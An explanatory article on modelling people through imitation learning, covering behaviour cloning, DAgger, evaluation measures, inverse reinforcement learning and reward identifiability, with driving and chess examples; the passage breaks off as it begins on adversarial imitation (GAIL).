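# Modelling users by imitation: apprenticeship learning, InfoGAIL and interpretable policies

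## What does it mean to model a person by imitation?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers mostly use it to automate tasks such as driving. The same methods can produce a model of the person recorded, which a system can use to predict what that person would do or describe how they decide.

Three families of methods model a person by imitation. Apprenticeship learning works out what the person seems to be trying to achieve and learns to achieve it about as well. Adversarial imitation trains a simulated person against a classifier until the classifier can no longer distinguish the simulation's behaviour from the real person's. Interpretable policy extraction expresses the person's behaviour as rules, beliefs or short programs that people can read. The three families share a vocabulary, which a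 small example can introduce.

### Overtaking a slow car

For *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) recorded human driving in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. In one task, the driver passes another car, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. There were 80 recordings of 100 frames each, with no label for the side on which the driver passed.

Every frame pairs a situation with an action. The situation (or state, s) is the picture of the road plus ten numbers for the car's velocity, the driver's last two actions and the damage to the car. The action (a) is three numbers, for steering, acceleration and braking. One recording from start to finish is a demonstration, or trajectory. The person who made it is the demonstrator, usually called the "expert" in the literature, even if they have no special skill. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each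 situation. If a driver passes on the left seven times in ten, then in their policy the probability of steering left is about 0.7 at the moment of pulling out.

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next situation, a distribution ρ₀ over starting situations, a reward function r that scores situations and actions, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For an overtaking driver, the reward function might add points for speed and subtract many more for a collision. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. Demonstrations show situations and actions but not the reward, which exists, if at all, only in the driver's head.

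"Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present situation and action, and an ordinary policy likewise depends only on the present situation. These are strong assumptions to make about a person. A single picture does not show how fast the car is moving, so velocity has to be supplied separately. It also does not show the lorry that the driver saw in the mirror five seconds ago. If that memory determines whether the driver goes left or right, the choice will look random, because the same picture can precede either one. Some of the randomness in a learned policy therefore comes from information the modeller doesn't have.

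### Copying, matching and explaining

Suppose half of drivers pass on the left and half on the right, and both sides are equally safe. A policy that always passes on the left drives as well as the people do, but half the time it passes on a different side from the driver it is modelling. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) distinguish replicating a person's actions from matching their performance, and pursue a third aim, understanding how the person decides. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) draw the same distinctions and focus mainly on how a person's decisions fall short of the ideal.

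A model that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others. A large network might predict almost perfectly which side each driver takes and how they steer, without explaining why they chose that side. A rule such as "go left unless the left-hand gap is under ten metres" could be wrong about one driver in five and still give a traffic engineer most of what they wanted to know.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat inferring a person's reward function as the way to learn why they act, whereas plain imitation only captures how. Hüyük and colleagues object that a reward function describes the whole task and doesn't explain individual actions. The overtaking drivers seem to support this objection. They all share the reward "get past quickly and don't crash", which explains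 why they overtake but not which side they choose. Adding a preference for the left to the reward would mostly restate the habit.

Researchers define "apprenticeship learning" differently. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list it as another name for imitation learning. Li and colleagues reserve it for methods that assume the demonstrator is optimal under some unknown reward, including adversarial imitation, which never specifies that reward explicitly. Jarrett and colleagues define it by its goal of earning as much reward as the demonstrator. From here on, it means learning to do as well as the demonstrator under an unknown reward.

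Which aim matters depends on what the model is for. Someone building a self-driving car would not want the car to copy a driver's habit of braking too late. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe methods that avoid copying such flaws by reducing the demonstrator's influence where the demonstrations look poor. But for someone modelling that driver, for example to warn them in time, the late braking is one of the most important things in the data to capture.

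*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks that predict the move a human made in a chess game instead of the best move. Maia matched between 46% and 52% of human moves, depending on the players' skill. The strong engines Stockfish and Leela matched at most 46% at any skill level. Adding tree search, the look-ahead that makes an engine strong, made Maia's predictions worse. Maia still only reproduces human moves and, as *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out, has no explicit model of the thinking behind them.

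A network trained only to imitate people can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess transcripts and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in its data. The cause is low-temperature sampling, which makes the model nearly always play the move it rates most likely, instead of drawing moves as often as people play them. If players make different mistakes, the most likely move tends to be one that most of them got right. This is useful for building a chess program, but the result is a poor model of a particular club player because it no longer makes that player's blunders.

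### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, ignores rewards. It treats the 80 overtaking recordings as 8,000 labelled examples, with the situation as input and the driver's action as label, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning. It picks the policy with the lowest average prediction error over the situations the demonstrator met. Behaviour cloning needs no simulator and no further help from the demonstrator. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that turned images of the road into steering commands.

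The policy learns only from situations that the demonstrator met, but once it is driving, its own actions determine what it meets next. Suppose that it picks a wrong action 2% of the time in situations like the demonstrator's. The chance of 50 steps without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%, and over the 100 frames of an overtaking run it drops to 13%. If the policy could correct each error immediately, 50 steps would contain one bad step on average. But a wrong turn of the wheel can put the car in a situation no demonstrator met, where the 2% figure no longer applies. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error, and the expected number of bad steps out of 50 is about 19.

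Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this problem of compounding error into a general bound. Let T be the horizon, meaning the number of steps, let ε be the cloned policy's error rate on the demonstrator's situations, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write J for the expected total cost and π* for the demonstrator's policy. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

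The bound contains T² because the first error can come at any of the T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and can then spoil up to T steps. With T = 50 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 50 extra bad steps, which is uninformative because no policy can fail at more than all 50 steps. Its rate of growth is more useful. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a policy that never recovers can expect about 1.3 bad steps in 50 but about 4.9 in 100, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected number of bad steps.

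How much of this happens in practice depends on how easily mistakes can be corrected. The bound is tight, since on some problems the loss does grow with the square of T. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) also derive a milder bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A policy with error rate ε in the situations that it encounters *itself* then loses at most uTε. In driving, u is small on an empty straight road but large just behind a slow car with the wheel pointing neither left nor right.

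The remedy is to train on the situations that the learner meets. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues built for this:

1. Collect demonstrations and clone a policy from them.
2. Let that policy act, with the demonstrator optionally taking some of the steps in early rounds.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each situation that came up.
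4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the procedure keeps the policy that performs best in validation. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the series loses no more than about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the data collected.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that a badly steered kart falls off. A human supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Cloning did not improve with more human laps, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program, the cloned Mario kept getting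 stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from well back, so the data had no examples of what to do right up against a wall.

DAgger has drawbacks that matter more for a user model than for a robot. The person has to be available, so old logs alone aren't enough. They also have to say what they would do in situations they might never have got into, such as driving with two wheels on the grass, so their answers are predictions rather than records of what they do.

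### Scoring the model

Four measures recur in this literature. A model can do well on one and badly on another, and none of them tests whether the model explains anything.

**Accuracy on held-out actions** is the share of a person's actions that the model predicts correctly in recordings kept back from training. Chess researchers call it move-matching accuracy. It is the main automatic measure in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which describes Allie, a model that also imitates how long people ponder and when they resign. Move-matching measures neither. Accuracy also counts every action equally. A model that gets 99 of the 100 frames of an overtaking run right may have missed only the frame in which the driver chose a side. And if drivers in the same situation split evenly between the two sides, no model can predict the side more than half the time. Guan, Liu and colleagues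 (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, make a related complaint that scores based on distance from the recorded path often penalise valid alternatives in driving research.

For continuous actions such as steering, researchers measure average error instead of accuracy. Squared error is an awkward choice for the overtaking drivers because the guess that minimises it is the average of left and right, which would steer the car straight into the slow one.

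**Likelihood** is the probability that the model gave to what the person did, usually reported as an average logarithm per action. It can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. For example, if half of drivers go left and half go right, a model that gives each side 0.5 and a model that gives the left 0.9 will both predict the correct side about half the time. Their average log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.20, and the second is lower because that model is overconfident.

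But a model can assign a high likelihood to a population's behaviour and still describe each person poorly. Suppose half of the drivers always pass on the left and the other half always pass on the right. A model that gives each side a probability of 0.5 is right about the population but wrong about every driver. It gives ten left passes by one driver a probability of 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. We can detect this error only if the records identify the driver.

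Accuracy and likelihood test the model only in situations that the demonstrator reached, so they can miss failures in other situations. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of driving networks and found only a weak correlation between prediction error on recorded data and driving quality. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.39 between squared error and driving success, and correlations above 0.6 for other error measures, such as mean absolute error. The mismatch still appears in *Lao Siji* (2026), on adapting the lane-keeping software openpilot, where longer training on human logs gave the lowest path error among a group of variants but also added the most at-fault failures.

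*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading driving models can turn at a junction. Starting from positions that a human driver had reached, four of the models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. When the same models drove by themselves through photorealistic reconstructions of real roads, they passed only 9% to 68% of turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. Further training on driving logs raised the pass rate of openpilot's lane-keeping model on one simulator from 19% to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%.

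Their results also complicate the usual account of compounding error. On the simulator where they drove each turn from several slightly different starts, the models corrected most of the starting error on the approach to the junction. Passing and failing drives mostly diverged inside the junction. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry, toward whichever side each model handled worse, made it fail a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed. This fits the role of u in the milder bound, because the same small error has little effect on a straight but a large one in a bend.

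**Similarity of rollouts** addresses this gap. A rollout is a sequence that the model produces by acting on its own. This test compares many rollouts with the demonstrations, for example on how fast the cars go and how often they pass on each side. The comparison often uses the occupancy measure, which records how often each combination of situation and action occurs when a policy runs. These frequencies can match the demonstrations on average even when individual rollouts are unlike anything a driver would do.

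Rollouts also need a simulator in which the other people behave sensibly. On HUGSIM, one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, the recorded human drive scores 0.88 in scenarios with no added traffic and 0.15 in scenarios with it, because the recorded driver could not react to cars added afterwards. *Lao Siji* found no measurable gain from making the car stop exactly where and for as long as the human had stopped, partly because the replayed cars behind it did not react and ran into it if it set off late. A faithful copy of a person can therefore score badly because of the simulator. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score from real recordings together with one from a simulator in which other road users react, which seems a reasonable minimum for user models too.

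**Reward earned** is the total score the policy collects, or a stand-in such as the distance driven before a crash. It is the natural measure for apprenticeship learning but the least informative about a particular person. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, a demonstrator who drove as fast as possible without colliding averaged a distance of 1,204. Behaviour cloning reached 702, and the team's full method, which added a bonus for speed to the imitation objective, reached 1,227. Measured by reward, the full method slightly improved on the human, but the same difference makes it a slightly inaccurate model of that person, at least in this respect.

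## Can a person's goals be recovered from their actions?

A score such as distance driven measures a driver's success only if distance is what the driver wanted. People usually haven't written down what they want, and they may not be able to. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what goes into highway driving: keeping a safe distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, holding a reasonable speed, and perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane. Both could drive, but neither thought they could say how much weight each of these should have. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates those weights from a person's driving.

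Abbeel and Ng proved that their method learns to do about as well as the driver, and pointed out that it may do so without finding the driver's real weights. This level of performance is enough for building a self-driving car, but often not for modelling the driver.

### Matching feature expectations

The method starts from features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a situation, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. It assumes that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of k such features,

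r(s) = w\* · φ(s) = w₁\*φ₁(s) + … + w_k\*φ_k(s),

where φ(s) is the list of features and w\* the unknown list of weights, scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. This is less restrictive than it looks. With a separate feature for every pair of situation and action, a weighted sum can express any reward at all. And if the real reward is only roughly a weighted sum, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest discrepancy.

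The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a policy is simply w\* · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Write μ\* for the demonstrator's feature expectations, which the modeller estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. If a learned policy comes within a distance δ of μ\*, then

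|w\* · μ(π) − w\* · μ\*| ≤ ‖w\*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ\*‖ ≤ δ.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w\* is at most 1. The bound holds for every possible w\*, so the learner only has to get close to μ\* and doesn't need to identify the true w\*.

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for getting close. The simpler one, the projection method, keeps track of a point m, the feature expectations of the best mixture of policies found so far:

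1. Pick any policy, measure its feature expectations and call the result m.
2. Set the weights to w = μ\* − m. If w is no longer than δ, stop.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the policy that earns the most under the reward w · φ(s), and measure its feature expectations μ.
4. Draw the straight line from m to μ, move m to the point on that line nearest to μ\*, and go back to step 2.

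In step 2, the weights give more reward to whatever the demonstrator does more of than the current mixture. The policy from step 3 scores at least as high on those weights as the demonstrator, so moving towards it always brings m closer to μ\*. The number of rounds grows a little faster than k/δ². The learner ends up with several policies and a probability for each. At the start of a trajectory, it draws one policy using these probabilities and follows it to the end.

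Abbeel and Ng tried the algorithms on a simulated three-lane highway, where the car always drove faster than the traffic. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and a person then picked the best of the algorithm's policies. For the careful style, the learned car spent 60.4% of its time in the right lane, against the demonstrator's 59.8%, and 9.0% in the left lane, against 13.3%. Over the six published features, the learned policy is about 0.05 from the demonstrator, so under any reward built from those features the two differ by at most that much per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. The match was looser when the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learned car collided slightly more often than the demonstrator and spent 32% of its time in the middle lane instead of 47%.

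Most of the weights look sensible. The collision weight is negative for the careful driver and strongly positive for the one who was hitting cars. But the fifth demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, and the collision weight was still slightly positive. Taken literally, that would mean this driver mildly preferred to hit other cars.

### A mixture that matches without resembling the person

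A learner can match a demonstrator's feature expectations and still behave very differently, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the features are the shares of time a driver spends in the left and right lanes. The demonstrator changes lanes on every trip and has feature expectations (0.6, 0.4). Suppose also that reinforcement learning returns only two policies, one that stays left, with expectations (1, 0), and one that stays right, with expectations (0, 1).

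If the projection method starts from the policy that stays left, then m = (1, 0) and the weights are μ\* − m = (−0.4, 0.4). The policy that stays right earns the most under these weights. The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through μ\* = (0.6, 0.4), so m moves there and the algorithm stops because the remaining distance is zero. The result is a mixture that stays left on 60% of trips and right on 40%.

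This mixture earns the same reward as the demonstrator under every reward that depends on these two features. But it never changes lanes, which the demonstrator does on every trip, so a device that used it to warn the driver before a lane change would never give a warning.

The weights don't describe the driver's goals any better. The only non-zero weights in the run were (−0.4, 0.4), which penalise the lane where the driver spends most of the time. If the algorithm had started from the policy that stays right, it would have produced (0.6, −0.6), which reverses the preference. Each set of weights describes what the current mixture lacks, so it depends on where the algorithm started.

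*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a similar example from real roads. Suppose someone drives 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that trip until it reached them.

Adding features helps rule out policies like the mixture above. If the modeller also counts lane changes, the mixture no longer matches, because it never changes lanes. The choice of features therefore determines which of a person's habits the model has to reproduce. If every pair of situation and action has its own feature, matching feature expectations means matching the whole occupancy measure, which is the starting point for adversarial imitation. With fewer features, many different ways of behaving still fit, and the modeller needs another criterion to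 choose between them.

### Noisy choice and maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the behaviour that assumes the least beyond the feature counts. A trajectory ζ has feature counts f(ζ), which are the sums of each feature along it. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories whose expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, H = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ).

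This is a standard constrained maximisation. Give each feature constraint a multiplier, collected in a list θ, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. The result is log P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) + constant, or

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

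This formula assumes that people choose noisily instead of always taking the best route, so a single detour no longer contradicts the model. A person takes a detour that is one unit worse than the best route about 37% as often as that route. Over many trips, the frequency of the detours shows how much the person minds them.

The modeller finds θ by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. For one trajectory, the log-likelihood is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's expected feature counts. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the gradient

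∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ),

where f̃ is the demonstrator's average feature counts. If the person uses more interstate than the model expects, the weight on interstate goes up. At the maximum the two sides are equal, so the model matches the demonstrator's feature counts and keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. Summing over every path would take far too long on a road map, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start, adding up the weight of all paths through each road. When actions have certain outcomes, the likelihood has no false peaks for the search to get stuck on.

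This model gives a different result for the lane example. If each trip has two halves and the driver spends each half in one lane, there are four possible trips: left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right. With a weight of zero, all four are equally likely and the expected share of time on the left is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.1 and the weight rises. It settles at about 0.81, where the probabilities are 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. The expected share on the left is then 0.6, and 48% of trips include a lane change.

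That is much better than never changing lanes, but the real driver changes lanes every time. Maximising entropy spreads probability over the behaviours that the features don't rule out, but it doesn't add information about the person that the features lack.

Maximising entropy over whole paths also differs from adding randomness at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which start on the same road. A model that picks at random between equally good actions at each junction gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. The same model gives different probabilities for the return journey, because the routes branch differently in that direction. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

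### What the person knew at the time

On a road map, turning right always leads to the same street, but in many other settings an action has uncertain results and the formula above needs changing. Ziebart and colleagues first handled this in 2008 with an approximation that multiplies each trajectory's probability by the probability of its random events. It assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

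When that assumption fails, the approximation can favour the worse option. For example, a driver might choose between a bridge, worth 1, and a ferry that is equally likely to be there, worth 3, or to have left, worth −3. The ferry is worth 0 on average. But the approximation gives the bridge a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the ferry a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻³ ≈ 10.1, so it predicts that the driver will choose the ferry 79% of the time. The exponential gives the good outcome far more weight than the bad one, as if the driver had some control over whether the ferry is there.

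Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by using causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty of each action given only what had happened up to that moment. Maximising it, subject to the same feature constraints, leads to a policy that one can calculate backwards from the end:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

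V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of taking an action and then carrying on in the same noisy way. V is a smoothed maximum of the Q values, whereas ordinary planning would use the largest Q. The model now averages over chance events before taking the exponential, so the ferry has Q = 0, the bridge has Q = 1, and the predicted probability of taking the ferry is 27%. This policy matches the original formula when nothing is random and there is no discounting. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, evaluated the approach on taxi routes, weeks of recorded indoor walking and multiplayer games that involve chance.

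### Taxi drivers and daily routines

The best-documented early test on real people used 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. Ziebart and colleagues logged more than 100,000 miles of driving by GPS over three months and fitted the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments. The features described road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, with extra versions for different times of day and reports of accidents and congestion.

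The team trained the model on 80% of the trips and tested it on the rest. Given the destination, it predicted 93.2% of 55,725 turning decisions correctly. Without time of day or traffic, it predicted 91.0% correctly. The best model that counted past choices at each junction reached 86.2%, and guessing reached 46.4%. For whole routes, the predicted path shared 82.6% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.5% for a planner that always chose the fastest route. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on 61% of trips, and the fastest-route planner did so on 44%.

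The advantage over counting fits the idea that weights carry over to new places. A model that has learned how much drivers dislike hard left turns can apply that anywhere. A counting model has little or no data at a junction where few trips to a given destination were recorded, and giving it the exact destination made its predictions worse because this split the data more finely.

Not all of the improvement came from modelling reasons, though. The team also gave each road segment its own adjustable cost to stand for influences it could not observe, which can make a road more or less attractive without explaining why. In the other 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues used only 22 counts of road and turn types and trained on 20% of the usable trips. That model matched 78.8% of route distance, against 77.7% for the closest rival, which also learned rewards, and 72.4% for the fastest route. The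 two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much the costs for individual roads contributed, but the smaller lead over the closest rival suggests that most of the benefit comes from learning a reward at all, and less from the particular form of noise.

The taxi model also describes the drivers as a group, because the team pooled the data from all 25 and learned one set of weights, although they could have fitted weights for each driver. Their own survey of 21 students who drove regularly suggests that pooling can hide large differences between drivers. On a familiar trip, no more than eight students ever chose the same one of seven routes, and 15 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather.

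In these tests, the model received the driver's destination, which most people would call the goal, and inferred how drivers traded off time, turns and types of road on the way there. To guess the destination, the team combined the model with the places where earlier trips had ended. A destination becomes more likely if the route so far is a sensible way to reach it. The average error was 6.7 km after a tenth of the trip and still above 3 km after nine tenths. Taxi drivers are a hard case because they visit so many places.

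Habits pose a different problem, since a person may repeat them without weighing the options. In *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior*, Banovic and colleagues (2016) used by-products of an existing activity-prediction algorithm to model routines, which they understand as the actions people take in the situations that trigger those actions. On two datasets, the routines predicted people's actions, and the links between situations and actions agreed with earlier research on those behaviours. This agreement helps check whether the description is plausible, which held-out accuracy doesn't do, but it doesn't test whether the weights behind the description are anyone's real preferences.

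In a follow-up, Banovic, Wang and colleagues (2017) labelled each person's driving by the routine that person generally showed, rather than labelling individual pieces of driving. They then classified new driving by how probable it was under the routine model. One application helped drivers notice and understand their own aggressive driving. Banovic's thesis (2018), *Computational Method for Understanding Complex Human Routine Behaviors*, used the models to explore what-if questions by changing a variable and simulating the resulting behaviour.

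More recent work applies the same approach to whole days. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, study the sequence of activities and trips in a person's day, since people mostly travel to do something at their destination. Liu and Li, in *Context-aware inverse reinforcement learning for modeling individuals’ daily activity schedules*, report that their model outperformed several imitation methods and a discrete choice model, the traditional tool of transport economics, on travel data. They also compared how well different methods recovered the reward, which requires knowing the true reward, and nobody knows that for a real traveller.

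### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of someone's policy doesn't determine their reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the situation, the condition is that in every situation s, and for every alternative action a,

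Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V is the value of following the policy under the reward in question. In words, the action that the person takes must lead to a future at least as good as the alternatives do. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because all futures are then equally good. Multiplying any reward that passes by a positive number gives another that passes, and so does adding a constant.

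Noisy choices remove some of this ambiguity, because how often a person picks the less preferred option shows how strong the preference is. For example, a driver may have only one decision, whether to pass on the left or the right. If the driver always passes on the left, the left could be better by any amount, or the two sides could be equally good. If the driver passes on the left seven times in ten, the maximum-entropy model gives a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A reward of zero for both sides would predict five in ten, which doesn't match the data.

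Over several steps, however, the reward is still far from unique. Rearranging the equations for the causal-entropy policy gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

For any V that assigns one number to each situation, this formula produces a reward under which the model behaves exactly like the observed policy. Different choices of V move reward earlier or later along the path.

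Suppose a commuter can walk to work by either of two roads and takes the right-hand one, which has a café, 80% of the time. One reward function gives 1.39 points for reaching the café, and another gives 1.39 points for taking the right-hand road, perhaps because it is prettier. (Ignoring discounting, 1.39 is log(0.8/0.2).) Both fit the records perfectly. If the café moves to the left-hand road, the first predicts that the commuter will take the right-hand road 20% of the time, while the second still predicts 80%. We can't tell which prediction is right from records made before the move, however many we have.

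### Separating goals from biases

So far the modeller has known how the person turns a reward into actions, whether by choosing the best action or by choosing noisily. With real people, the modeller has to guess this too. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. One observed policy then has many explanations. The person may be maximising some reward r, minimising −r and so failing at everything they want, or following a fixed habit without having any preferences.

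A driver who brakes too late may enjoy hard braking, or may dislike it but misjudge distances. The recordings can be identical in both cases. The difference matters to someone designing a warning system, because a driver who misjudges distances would welcome an earlier warning, while one who enjoys hard braking would switch it off.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help to identify their goals. Maximising a reward and minimising its negative have descriptions of almost the same length, so we cannot choose between them by simplicity. An explanation that gives the person no preferences at all is about as short as a description of the behaviour can be. The true account of the person's preferences and biases is probably longer, because it contains information that the behaviour does not.

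It seems right to reject the idea that a commuter is trying to be late and failing, but the reason comes from what we already know about commuters and lateness, not from the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions of this kind, and in practice people make them about each other all the time. Cases like late braking are harder because common knowledge doesn't settle which explanation is true.

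Assumptions about the planner can also be only slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models (perfect optimality, noisy choice and causal entropy) before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Some mistakes do little harm. If a person is twice as noisy as the causal-entropy model assumes, the inferred weights all come out at half their true size, but their proportions are still correct.

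Noise is more troublesome when it varies. Suppose a taxi driver is tired at night and chooses more randomly. A model with separate weights for each time of day can account for the extra errors only through lower weights at night, so the driver will appear to care less about every kind of road then.

A modeller who assumes the wrong discount factor can badly misjudge what a person values. Suppose that a student values passing an exam twice as much as an evening out, that the exam is ten steps away, and that the student discounts each step by γ = 0.933. Since 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5, the student values the two options equally now and chooses between them at random. A modeller who assumes γ = 0.99 will calculate 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and conclude that passing is worth only about 1.1 evenings out, mistaking the student's impatience for a weaker desire to pass. In a 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity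 of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate concluded that even very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### How far the problem can be reduced

Watching the same person in more than one environment resolves the commuter's case. Once the café has moved, a few weeks of records would show whether the commuter follows it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for people who choose with the kind of noise described above. If the same reward produces a person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, that reward is unique up to an added constant. Each environment has its own V in the equation for r, and requiring the same reward in both rules out most choices of V.

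The taxi data already have some of this variety, because each destination poses a slightly different planning problem. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the same weights apply to every destination, so a weight that suited only airport trips would predict other trips badly. But the road network stays the same, so features that always occur together there, such as wide roads and high speed limits, remain hard to separate.

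However, observing a person in new environments does not separate their goals from their biases. Someone who maximises r and someone who minimises −r behave identically in every environment. Less extreme cases are more worrying in practice, because a driver who misjudges distances will probably misjudge them on other roads too.

To recover a person's goals from their actions, the modeller has to state the person's biases or measure them. The exam example has a definite answer if the modeller can learn how steeply the student discounts the future from another source, such as choices between money now and money later. The modeller can also use a task with a known reward, such as paying the late-braking driver for smooth stops in a simulator. If the driver still brakes late, misjudgement becomes the more likely explanation. These methods work only if people have the same biases in the test as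 in ordinary life, an assumption that further experiments can check. Models in which the person has false beliefs about their situation extend the same idea.

Many uses don't require a unique reward. Every reward that fits a person's policy in one environment makes the same predictions there, even if it is very wrong about why the person acts. The taxi model could predict nine turns in ten without anyone determining whether drivers avoided small roads because those roads were slow or because they were stressful. Ziebart and colleagues similarly say that their model avoids routes that drivers find stressful without representing stress.

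They also proposed using the weights to recommend routes to other drivers. Unlike prediction, this assumes that other people would want to do what the demonstrators do. That is reasonable for taxi drivers who know the city well, but not for a driver who brakes too late.

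## How does adversarial imitation learning copy behaviour?

Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to find any remaining differences between the demonstrator's behaviour and the policy's. The policy receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Feature matching would also cover all of a person's habits if every pair of situation and action had its own feature, but there are too many pairs to list when each one combines a picture of the road with three continuous controls.

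*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the standard version of adversarial imitation learning. It adapts generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training an image generator against a classifier. GAIL is still a standard starting point, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) teaches it as one of three foundational methods, alongside behaviour cloning and DAgger.

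### From rewards to occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

the discounted number of times that the policy meets situation s and takes action a. The policy's expected reward is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under every reward function.

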